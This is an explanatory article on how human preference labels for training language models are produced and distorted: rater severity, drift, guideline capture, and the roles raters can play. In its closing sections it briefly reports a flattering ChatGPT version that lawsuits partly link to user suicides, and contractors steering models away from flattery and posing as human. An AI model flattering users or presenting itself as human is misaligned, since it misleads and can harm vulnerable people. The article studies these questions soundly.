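# Rater severity, drift and guideline capture in human preference data for language models

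## How preference labels are made and what can distort them

Human preference data are records of what people think of a language model's answers. Usually, a person reads two responses to the same request and marks which one they think is better. Companies train models on these judgments using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method suits requests for which nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could have written neither.

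Raters differ from one another, and a rater's own standards sometimes change over a few months. Some raters mark harshly, and some never use the ends of the scale. They also follow instructions written by a company, so even raters who agree perfectly may be applying the company's idea of a good answer when its customers have a different one. Rater differences and company instructions both affect what the labels can represent, and a check for one problem will not find the other.

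### From the rater's screen to the trained model

A label involves three parties. The guideline author is whoever at the company writes the rating instructions and settles hard cases. The rater, whom many papers call an annotator or labeler, is paid to judge responses. The user types requests into the finished product and usually takes no part in the rating.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what to do about a landlord who will not return a deposit. The company takes this prompt (the text a user sends) from its logs and has its model write two responses. Response A is six sentences long. It advises a written demand with a deadline, then a claim in small-claims court, and ends with a draft letter. Response B is a page long. It explains that the law differs from place to place, goes through the landlord's possible defenses and recommends a lawyer. A rater reads both and chooses B, because under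 the guidelines raters should favor responses that refer legal questions to a professional. The company stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. That record is a preference label, a judgment that one response is better than another. A score that implies such a judgment is also a preference label.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected preference labels for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The RLHF Book, a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, still treats this procedure as the standard method. OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, who had not written most of the prompts they judged. It trained them, gave them detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. It told them to put helpfulness to the user first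 when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same rater could prefer a response under one instruction and reject it under the other.

To speed up the work, each rater ranked four to nine responses at once. A ranking of K responses gives K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36.

The company next trains a reward model on the labels. The reward model is a language model altered to take in a prompt and a response and output a single number, the reward. In the last stage, the language model being trained writes responses to another set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from its starting point. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train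 its reward model and 31,000 prompts without human labels for the last stage. Whatever the reward model learned from the landlord question can therefore affect answers about unpaid wages, medical bills and wills that no rater saw.

### The Bradley-Terry reward model

To get from clicks to numbers, developers assume a rule that connects them. The usual rule comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Bradley and Terry. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the course that accompanies the book, starts from the idea that each item has a positive strength, p, and that A beats B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r lets the reward r be any number, positive or negative, and gives

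$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, the probability that a rater will choose A is 50%. If A's reward is one point higher, the probability is 73%, rising to 88% for a lead of two points and 95% for three. The lead is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater will choose A, and its unit is called the logit. The many-facet Rasch model, which splits a rating into response quality, difficulty of the criterion, rater severity and scale thresholds, uses the same unit.

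The probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding ten to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so a reward of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with other rewards.

Training also needs a measure of how far the current rewards are from the raters' choices. This is the loss, and for one label it is

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

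The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chose response B and the model had scored B two points above A, that probability was 88% and the loss is 0.13. If the model had instead scored A two points above B, the probability was 12% and the loss is 2.13. Training repeatedly adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss, which raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. A pair has a strong effect on this adjustment if the model ranked it wrongly, and little effect if the model already ranked it correctly by a wide margin.

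This formula includes a reward for each response but no term for the rater. If 73% of raters choose B, the best-fitting reward for B is about one point higher than for the other response, whether the remaining 27% misread the screen, held a considered minority view or were working from last month's guidelines. Splits like this are common. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed about 73% of the time, which they considered quite high for such a complex task.

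### Scores, choices and verdicts

Some projects ask raters to score each response on its own, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, rather than choose between responses. Developers can turn these scores into preference labels by pairing a high-scoring response with a lower-scoring one to the same prompt. Direct comparison is more common, according to Lambert's chapter *Preference Data*.

Raters comparing two responses either pick the better one or grade their preference on a scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no tie, so raters had to favor one response. Most developers discard the grade and keep only the winner. For Llama 2, Meta used the grade to train its reward model to score the preferred response higher by a wider margin when the preference was strong, but it dropped this method for Llama 3 after the gains shrank.

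The remaining format is the verdict, which puts a response or a pair into a category such as "fails the task", "gives harmful advice" or "both are bad". OpenAI's raters answered eleven yes-or-no questions of this kind about InstructGPT's responses and also scored their quality from 1 to 7. A verdict can record that both responses are bad, which a forced choice leaves out. If both responses had given the tenant a wrong deadline, the rater would still have had to click one of them, and the label would look like any other. Lambert notes that the chosen response is often just the better of those on offer, and that all of them may be wrong.

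### How raters differ

The scores below are invented. Three raters score the same four responses from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent), and one of them, Ines, scores them again eleven weeks later.

| Rater | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, week 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 4.75 |
| Omar, week 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2.75 |
| Ruth, week 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.75 |
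| Ines, week 12 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3.75 |

Severity is a rater's stable tendency to score lower than other raters do on responses of the same quality, and its opposite is leniency. Omar is severe, but he ranks the four responses in the same order as Ines, so his severity does little damage as long as both of them score everything. It can produce wrong labels when they divide the work. If only Ines scores response 2 and only Omar scores response 3, the scores are 4 and 3, and response 2 becomes the preferred response even though both raters think response 3 is better.

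Ruth has the same average as Ines, so a manager who looked only at averages would pass her. But Ruth shows centrality, a tendency to keep to the middle of the scale. Her scores for the four responses tie in three of the six possible pairs. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, warn that centrality can hide real differences in quality this way.

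Ines drifted between week 1 and week 12. Drift is a change over time in the standard that a rater, or a whole pool of raters, applies. Her drift is easy to spot because the responses stayed the same. An unchanged response that raters score again at intervals is called an anchor item. Without one, nobody could tell whether Ines had become stricter or the responses had become worse. Drift in a whole pool is harder to see because raters whose standards shift together still agree with each other. Drift also occurs outside AI, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on work-sample tests, says test programs need to monitor drifting severity.

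One strict rater can hide an improvement in average ratings. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 recorded job interviews conducted by an AI voice agent. The ratings were used to monitor the agent, not to train it, but the same arithmetic applies to preference ratings. One reviewer scored alone until late May, when a second joined and took roughly half of each batch. On the same batches, the second reviewer scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first, which lowered the batch average by about 0.4 standard deviations. The raw trend went flat when the second reviewer joined, but after adjustment for who had scored what, the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August. The severity estimate depends almost entirely on these two reviewers and assumes that neither of them drifted.

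Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish think AI projects are more exposed to rater effects than school examinations are. Large testing companies keep big pools of experienced raters, and some research has found that large rater effects are not common there. AI developers often recruit raters through crowdsourcing sites or for short projects. These pools can be small and less well trained, so a few unusual raters may shift the labels.

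### Why agreement is not enough

The common remedy for disagreement is a calibration session, in which raters score the same examples, compare results and move towards one reading of the guidelines. Omar might explain that he took points off for missing sources. The guideline author might rule that sources are optional, and Omar would then score closer to Ines. Buyers of preference data also go through a calibration period. It takes up the first weeks of the six-week contract that Lambert gives as typical, and the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones.

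In such a session, raters settle on the guideline author's reading. This does no harm if users would judge by the same standard. Guideline capture (not an established term) occurs when labels follow the guideline author's standard where it differs from the users'. It is unclear how common this is. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists among the field's open questions whether raters follow their instructions or their own values, and whether labels made at work transfer to end users.

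Raters can agree with one another and still misjudge what users find helpful. In the landlord question, suppose a hundred well-calibrated raters all choose B, the page that recommends a lawyer, while a hundred tenants with a missing deposit would all choose A, because it contains a letter they can send. The raters' labels have perfect reliability, which is the degree to which repeated or independent ratings agree. Validity is the degree to which ratings measure what they are used to measure, and these labels have none as a measure of what tenants find helpful. Estimating rater severity or collecting a second round of ratings from the same pool would not reveal the problem. Detecting it requires evidence from outside the pool, in this case the tenants' own choices.

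The guideline author may have had a good reason, since a tenant could lose the case by sending a confident letter that cites the wrong law. The labels are valid as a measure of whether responses follow the company's policy on legal advice. They become invalid when the company presents them as a measure of what users prefer.

Unanimity also strengthens the mistake's effect on the reward model. When raters split 73 to 27, the model is trained to score the preferred response one point higher, but when they are unanimous, the training labels set no upper limit on that lead. A company that improves agreement without checking what its raters agree on may therefore reinforce the wrong standard.

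### Preference labels in 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. For mathematics and code, developers often use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer or runs the code without a rater. For open-ended tasks, some use rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes these as explicit criteria that a language model scores one by one, after which a program combines the results into a reward. Many teams also replace human choices with feedback written by a model. Developers still use preference labels where no answer is simply correct, as with tone, clarity or advice to a tenant.

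NVIDIA's recent models combine several of these methods. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning stage in which each sample goes to either a verifier or a reward model, depending on the task. NVIDIA also trains a separate "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data. Its reward model is generative, meaning that it writes an assessment rather than only giving a number, and the reward is its mean score across the rubric's criteria. The final model then learns from several specialized teachers in two rounds, and the alignment teacher handles 20% of the prompts in one and 30% in the other.

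*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that generative reward models generalize better than Bradley-Terry models. NVIDIA still trained Nano's generative reward model against recorded preference rankings and helpfulness scores, so where people supplied those scores, a harsh rater's low ratings become part of the target. The data came from HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preferences; votes on Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models; and synthetic safety examples. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the same mixture, so the habits of one group of raters can pass into more than one model.

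Most companies publish far less about their preference data. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that nobody outside the companies knows how the latest models balance human and AI feedback. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" as one of several types of text. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the training data and methods for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed.

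Rating guidelines are just as hard to obtain. Lambert notes that labs normally keep them private, so outsiders cannot check whether a trained model reflects what its raters were supposed to reward. OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions in 2022 but later deleted them, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy on his book's website.

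## Deciding whose judgment the labels should represent

A rater comparing two replies to a tenant, a letter the tenant can send and a page that recommends a lawyer, could give a personal opinion, apply the company's policy or guess what tenants would want. A company might reasonably pay for any of these. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers rarely make clear which one they want. Developers need to decide before they write guidelines, because the decision affects whom they should hire, what they should ask raters and what counts as a mistake.

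### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne describes three roles for raters. In extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge themselves. The designers are the people who build the training pipeline, including the guideline author. A rater should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any answer they think is wrong.

Raters can instead supply evidence, which gives the designers a reason to change their minds. The evidence may concern a fact, such as whether the deadline in the tenant's letter is legally correct, or what a community believes or prefers, such as whether tenants find it useful to be told to see a lawyer.

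Raters with authority make the decision. Because they are a random or representative group of the public, their choice gives the company a reason to act even if the question has no correct answer. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". No single rater has this authority, and the company must also consent to the arrangement, which companies rarely do openly.

The difference shows when a company disagrees with its raters. Suppose most of them choose the letter and the company's policy team prefers the lawyer. If the raters were meant to extend the company's own judgment, the team corrects the labels. If they were supplying evidence, the team has to reconsider its view, though it may have stronger evidence for that view. If the raters had authority, the team trains the model on their choice even though it disagrees.

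The table sets out what each role requires at four points in the pipeline, with example questions from Coyne.

| Role | Whom to hire | How to word the question | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Designers' own answers; agreement among raters | A majority is usually enough |
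| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Agreement among raters | A majority is usually enough |
| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or people who read the community well | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Neither of these checks | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Neither of these checks | A question of fairness; majority rule is a starting point |

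The column on checking is the easiest to get wrong. Companies often test raters with gold answers, which the designers settle in advance and compare with what the rater chose. This measures how closely a rater resembles the designers, so it is a fair test of extension but a poor test of evidence about community views. Agreement among raters is no better a test of that evidence. If 60% of tenants would choose the letter and 40% the lawyer, an accurate sample of tenants will disagree, and a manager who trains them until they agree removes the split the company wanted to measure.

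Majority voting suits factual questions because of Condorcet's jury theorem. If each rater is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three raters is right 78% of the time and a vote of eleven is right 92% of the time. The gain disappears when raters share a mistake, for instance one they all took from the same guidelines.

When labels are meant to represent what a community thinks, the size of the majority matters, and a company that stores only the winning response loses that information. OpenAI saved money on InstructGPT by having a single contractor label most comparisons, so it had no data on how raters disagreed about those pairs.

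### Which roles can share a pipeline

Coyne finds extension and authority inconsistent. A group that represents the public has authority over a company's decision only if it is independent of the company. Suppose a company invites 200 randomly chosen adults to decide how its chatbot should handle legal questions. It then drops the 60 who disagree most with its policy team, trains the rest on worked examples and overrides them when they depart from those examples. Each step makes sense if the aim is to copy the policy team, but together they remove the only reason to treat the group's answers as the public's decision.

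Extension and evidence usually conflict as well, because raters would have to follow two standards at once. Coyne allows one exception, which is when the designers want to track somebody else's judgment, so that their policy on usefulness is "whatever tenants find useful". Raters who extend that policy should know what tenants want, and a gold answer should come from tenants rather than from the guideline author. This does not give tenants authority, because the company has chosen to consult them and could stop.

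A company can easily claim that it wants its labels to represent tenants' judgment. One way to test the claim is to see whether the company changes a gold answer when tenants' choices contradict it.

Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne borrows a comparison with juries from the philosopher David Estlund, in which people have reason to accept a verdict both because jurors tend to find the truth and because they are chosen at random.

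A single response can raise questions that call for different roles. Someone who knows housing law should judge whether the tenant's deadline is correct, tenants should judge whether the draft letter helps, and the company may want to make the final decision on tone. Coyne therefore recommends splitting the rating task into separate criteria, each with its own pipeline. He would use extension for style, evidence about facts for medication doses, and evidence about community views for offensive language.

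He would use authority to decide whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. The question has a factual answer, but he thinks refusing to give it raises a problem of democratic legitimacy. This recommendation seems to me the hardest to accept, because a representative panel could vote to withhold a true answer.

Separate pipelines cost more, and somebody must still decide how much each criterion counts. Coyne replies that any single reward already contains such a weighting, whether or not anyone chose it. The company can also ask whether designers, evidence or representatives should settle the weighting. That shifts the question of whose judgment to use from the labels to the weights without answering it, but it does force someone to write the weights down.

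### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Researchers who label hate speech had already faced a similar choice. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call annotation prescriptive when raters must apply one belief set out in guidelines, and descriptive when the dataset's creators encourage raters to apply their own. They recommend that creators choose one approach explicitly. They argue that without this choice, the labels neither show what people believe nor apply a single belief consistently.

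One experiment randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group was asked, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two were asked whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, one with detailed guidelines and the other with only a short definition. Average agreement was about 94% with the detailed guidelines, 74% for personal opinion and 72.5% with the short definition. The detailed guidelines therefore drew people away from their own views far more than the short definition, which had little effect.

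Prescriptive annotation suits a company that needs one particular behavior. A social media platform, for example, has to train its moderation model on its own content policy, whatever its raters think of that policy. Disagreement between raters is also useful, because it means that either a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear, and the company can fix both problems. Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines make the chosen belief visible, so outsiders can challenge it. But outsiders can only do so if the guidelines are published, and AI companies normally keep theirs private.

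Descriptive annotation can show a developer where people differ. Röttger and colleagues cite a study across eight countries in which people varied widely in how harmful they found sexually explicit language, while people in every country regarded support for mass murder as very harmful. A developer who knew this could treat the two kinds of content differently. However, the method is expensive because representing a population's views on one item takes dozens or even hundreds of raters. One project that recruited 641 raters could cover only 15 items. It can also be hard to tell whether an unusual label reflects a rater's opinion or carelessness.

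The two distinctions overlap only partly. When the designers write the guidelines, prescriptive annotation is usually extension, because raters are applying the designers' judgment. In descriptive annotation, a rater's opinion could be either evidence for the company to weigh or a vote it must respect.

In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) apply the distinction to data for training language models. They also ask who chose the qualities that raters judge in the first place. A company can let raters define "helpful" after deciding on its own that helpfulness is what counts. They cite Google's LaMDA project as an example of the prescriptive approach because it defined safety by objectives taken from Google's AI Principles. They also point out that OpenAI researchers mixed the two approaches on one page of a 2019 paper, calling the evaluation of summaries subjective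 and then describing disagreement among raters as "noise".

### What companies tell their raters

OpenAI's researchers wrote of InstructGPT that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy to OpenAI's preferences. They explained that they wrote the instructions and answered the raters' questions about hard cases. Coyne therefore treats InstructGPT as a case of extension. The researchers also listed other influences, including the raters and the customers whose prompts they used, and did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

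Anthropic took the opposite approach in the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful. The one rule they imposed was that "lying isn't helpful". They chose workers for the quality of their writing and did not remove anyone for disagreeing with the researchers, although workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time.

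Coyne counts this as evidence, but it is weak evidence about the public, because roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data when the researchers first selected their preferred workers. Coyne also objects that Anthropic diluted the workers' judgment by discussing hard cases with them on Slack, a workplace chat service. This criticism may be unfair, because Bai and colleagues mention only fair pay and a way to report problems where they describe setting up the channel.

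More recent information comes from one detailed public statement and several leaks. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of people have contributed text, anyone at the company can propose changes, and staff from a range of departments approve the final version. OpenAI also takes public feedback, including through a project it calls collective alignment. But OpenAI does not present the Model Spec as the manual its raters use.

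Some of those manuals have leaked. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarize what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of responses. The user never gets to correct the summary. One guide describes the desired style as "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and other internal documents show contractors steering ChatGPT away from flattery and from presenting itself as human. The raters therefore estimate what a user wanted, which is evidence, and also apply OpenAI's view of how a chatbot should talk, which is extension.

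Guidelines can also pass through an outside supplier. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found 85 documents from the data company Scale AI that anyone with the link could open. They included at least seven confidential manuals on problems with Google's chatbot Bard, with guidance for contractors on handling those problems.

The labor supplier Mercor publishes a template for clients, *Example RLHF guidelines*. Its stated aim is to learn which responses people prefer and to match "the expectations of users", but raters must rank responses by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order". The two instructions would be consistent if Mercor's client had learned this order from users, but the template doesn't indicate that it did. In one version, raters also write the prompts and judge whether a response solves their own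 task, which at least puts them in the position of a user.

### How guidelines become the raters' standard

A series of ordinary management steps can produce guideline capture without anyone acting in bad faith, because each step brings the raters' judgments a little closer to the guideline author's.

The wording of the guidelines can override a rater's own judgment. InstructGPT's final evaluations put truthfulness and harmlessness first, but raters could make an exception if one response was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a "high stakes domain". Because OpenAI listed legal advice as an example of such a domain, a rater who thought the tenant's letter much more useful but slightly riskier would have had to choose the page about lawyers, and the same rule would have decided many similar comparisons.

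In the next step, screening, OpenAI asked applicants to flag sensitive text and rank responses, then compared their answers with its researchers' answers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each task. Applicants also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored, with a soft cutoff of 6 out of 7. Finally, OpenAI asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge, because it wanted a team that could recognize sensitive speech about many groups. That question conflicts with the agreement tests, which favor applicants who judge as the researchers do. Coyne cites this as a minor example of a pipeline with conflicting steps.

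An agreement test can screen out most of the applicants who hold the majority view, as an invented example shows. Of 100 applicants, 60 prefer practical help with legal problems and 40 prefer a referral to a lawyer, as the researchers do. The test has 40 pairs, and the answers to 12 of them depend on this preference. On the other 28, every applicant has a 90% chance of matching the researchers. On the 12, the chance is 90% for applicants who prefer referrals and 10% for those who prefer practical help. The average score is then 36 out of 40 for the first group and about 26 for the second. With a pass mark of 30, almost all of the 40 pass, but only about three of the 60 do. People who prefer practical help fall from 60% of the applicants to 7% of the raters before any training data is labeled, and the company can't see this from the test results.

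Raters who pass then study worked examples. Coyne notes that in OpenAI's 2019 work, the researchers gave raters about 100 comparisons that the researchers had judged themselves. Examples influence raters because imitating an example is easier than interpreting a rule.

The best numbers on this come from a different kind of data, test items written by crowdworkers. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 datasets for testing language understanding. The workers had read a task description and an average of 8.4 examples before writing their items. On average, the most common word pattern in a dataset's examples appeared in 72.7% of those examples and 60.5% of the items the workers wrote. In one dataset, questions asking for somebody's name made up 36% of the examples and nearly 60% of the workers' items.

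To check whether some tasks naturally call for certain questions, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples. For questions about how long events last, the usual "how long" wording made up 68% of questions when the instructions included examples and 38% when they did not. For the task with the name questions, the figures were 32% and 8%. Ten people are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, but it was in the same direction in both tasks.

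The bias also made models look better than they were. On seven of the datasets, Parmar and colleagues trained models only on items that fitted the pattern. The smaller models averaged 55.9 points out of 100 on test items that fitted the pattern and 42.2 on the rest. The gap was narrower for larger models. When the same instructions produce both the training and the test items, most test items share the bias, so the weakness is hard to see in the overall score.

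Most of these datasets consist of questions and answers, and none of this work measured preference labels. Copying a phrase is also easier than adopting a judgment. A rater who sees four examples in which the cautious response wins might learn to prefer caution, or only to pick the longer response. I think the study is good evidence that examples shape what workers produce, but not of how much they shift preferences.

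Once work begins, gold answers pressure raters to keep giving the expected labels. A rater who chooses the letter and sees the system mark it wrong has a good reason to choose the lawyer next time if they want to keep the job. They may still believe the letter is better, but the label does not record that.

Raters take hard cases to the guideline author. In InstructGPT's shared chat room, the researchers' answers could guide every rater who read them. If one rater asks whether a chatbot may draft a letter to a landlord and the answer is no, the others may apply that answer to letters to employers and insurers. An outsider with the written guidelines would then be missing the part of the standard that exists only in the chat.

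The last step is to remove raters who keep disagreeing. Under extension this is sound practice, but I found little public evidence of how often it happens. Anthropic banned a few of its early workers, but for very low-quality data rather than disagreement. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes OpenAI projects with more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review the work of others. The dismissals it reports were for using AI to do the work. Still, a reviewer who can spot AI-written feedback can also spot unpopular opinions, and contractors know that someone is checking.

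Not every rater follows the guidelines. Cox spoke to a contractor who had worked for several AI companies and who sometimes chose responses at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst one. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) had two people label 200 sentences as subjective or objective using 12 written guidelines. Both reported that, as the work went on, they relied more on their own criteria and consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. They may have been following the guidelines less, or they may have learned them so well that they no longer needed to check them.

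The labels do not record the reason for a choice, so they cannot show which guideline, if any, decided it. Ruggeri and colleagues propose that raters mark which guideline applies and that researchers then turn those marks into labels. A second pair of raters who worked this way took about 150 minutes per hundred sentences, compared with 60 for the usual method. That is a lot of extra time for a large project, but a company could use the method on a small sample to learn which of its rules were deciding the labels.

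### Is following the guidelines a fault?

A guideline author could fairly object that all of this describes raters doing their job. The company answers for what its chatbot says, so it should decide what a good answer is. Users also do not always know what is good for them. The tenant who likes the confident letter may lose in court, and a company that trained its chatbot on users' immediate preferences might teach it to flatter them. Cox notes that plaintiffs in several lawsuits partly blame an overly flattering version of OpenAI's ChatGPT for users' suicides.

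If nobody defines "helpful", the people labeling the data decide what it means. In Anthropic's early data, a group of twenty prolific crowdworkers made most of these decisions, and nobody wrote down their reasons, so the public cannot dispute them. OpenAI argues that being "helpful and safe" involves value judgments that people will not all agree on, and that a company should therefore publish its choices, so the public can tell a mistake from a policy and dispute either.

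Coyne accepts much of this. He thinks companies have a legitimate interest in how their products speak, which favors extension for style and, less strongly, elsewhere. He also sees a benefit in keeping the developer responsible, so that someone is answerable for harm. He objects when companies use extension but describe it as something else, which he calls misattribution. If a company screens raters for agreement with its staff, corrects them with gold answers and then announces that "people preferred" the result, it appears to have deferred to the public. Responsibility for a bad answer then seems to shift to the raters or the public, although the company made the decisions. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", a term from the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham.

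I think this reply succeeds, so obedient raters are a fault only when the company needed, or claimed to have, someone else's judgment. The InstructGPT paper largely avoids this criticism because it states whose preferences were used. A client who adopted Mercor's template unchanged would be more open to the criticism, because they would be promising labels that reflect users' expectations while giving raters a fixed order of priorities.

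Who writes the guidelines matters more than how closely raters follow them. Coyne discusses Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside body, chosen perhaps because it is representative, writes the principles that a language model applies. When the model follows them strictly, it carries out that body's judgment, and the developer's preferences have much less influence.

On politically contested questions, Coyne thinks extension risks elitism and paternalism even when a company describes it honestly, and he would prefer binding input from the community. Outsiders can comment on OpenAI's Model Spec and sometimes change the text, but the company's staff approve it, so in Coyne's terms the public supplies evidence and has no authority.

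## Training raters and holding calibration sessions

Two raters can read the same guidelines and apply them differently, so companies train raters before the work begins and hold calibration sessions. Training might change how severe raters are, how consistent they are from one response to the next, or what they take a word like "helpful" to mean. Language testers, employers and medical schools have studied these effects for decades. Their results suggest that training mostly improves consistency, and that harsh raters often remain harsher than their colleagues.

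### The steps of a calibration session

A calibration session needs examples with reference scores settled in advance. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI prepared for a project on summarizing Reddit posts. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, hired a few raters to do the same and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) recommends that experts refine the criteria until their agreement reaches a set level before anyone uses their scores as a baseline. As with gold answers, a company that wants tenants' judgment needs reference scores from tenants.

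Raters start by scoring the examples alone, without seeing the reference scores. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of how medical schools and similar institutions prepare examiners. In one study, examiners engaged less with a recorded performance if they already knew the expert panel's score.

Suppose the reference scores for four answers to the landlord question are 3, 4, 5 and 7. Omar, the severe rater from the earlier example, gives 1, 2, 3 and 5. Ruth, who keeps to the middle of the scale, gives 4, 5, 5 and 5. Omar is two points low every time, while Ruth is too generous to the two weakest answers and too harsh on the best. The session leader can check whether a rater is consistent by including the same response twice, far enough apart that the rater won't remember the first score.

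Scoring independently in this way gives raters useful practice as well as serving as a diagnosis. *Rater training*, an experiment published in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, found that repeated practice ratings made people more accurate and that feedback on those ratings increased the effect.

Raters get feedback by comparing their scores with the reference scores. Severity can change quickly at this step, because Omar can add two points to every score tomorrow without changing his mind about any response. He may also decide that the reference scores are wrong. In another study that Thampy and colleagues reviewed, researchers interviewed 16 examiners about this step. Some had moved towards the panel's score. Others had dismissed it, particularly if they found the panel's reasons unconvincing, so reference scores need convincing written reasons.

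Raters are most likely to change how they read a criterion during discussion. Omar might say that he takes off points for missing sources, and Ruth that she never gives a 7 because she thinks it means "perfect". But people in a group may also agree because they want to fit in. Researchers on the Reddit project agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Hagendorff and Fabi advise caution about the last figure, citing psychological research on conformity dating to the 1930s. A leader can limit conformity by having raters write down a score and a reason before anyone speaks, and by keeping those notes.

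The guideline author then makes a ruling, for example that sources are optional. The author should add the ruling to the guidelines with a date, so that absent raters can follow it and analysts can tell which labels came before it. A ruling changes how raters read one criterion but does not define the difference between a 4 and a 5, so Omar may stop penalizing missing sources and still be severe.

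Raters next take a qualifying test on new examples, with no discussion. The test selects raters more than it changes them. On the Reddit project, OpenAI kept raters who met minimums for speed and agreement with its researchers. Hagendorff and Fabi would require at least ten adequate practice ratings and suggest tolerating a difference of one point from the expert on a six-point scale. With that tolerance, a rater who is one point too harsh on every example would pass with a perfect record, so the leader should check the average difference from the reference scores as well as the number of adequate ratings.

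Short tests also pass many raters who should fail. On a test of 20 comparisons with a pass mark of 15, a rater who would match the reference answers 65% of the time in the long run still passes about one time in four, and one who would match them 75% of the time fails nearly four times in ten. With 100 comparisons and a pass mark of 75, the weaker rater passes only about 2% of the time.

Many institutions require refresher sessions, but none of the 20 studies in the medical review tested whether refreshers work. OpenAI instead gave raters on its Reddit project continuous feedback. Each rater received 10 to 20% of their questions from a shared pool, and the researchers could show raters cases where they had disagreed with each other. The researchers also held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements with raters by video call. Such feedback may stop raters from slipping back to an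 old standard, which would show up in the labels as drift.

### Why severity survives training

The clearest evidence on rater training comes from language tests. In *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, Cushing Weigle (1998) studied eight experienced and eight new raters on UCLA's placement test in English as a second language. They scored overlapping sets of essays, 60 in all, before and after training. Cushing Weigle used a many-facet Rasch model to estimate each rater's severity and assess their consistency. Before training, the new raters were generally harsher and less consistent than the experienced ones. Training narrowed the gap and made most raters more consistent, but significant differences in severity remained. Because the study compared the same raters before and after training, some of the improvement may have come from practice rather than training.

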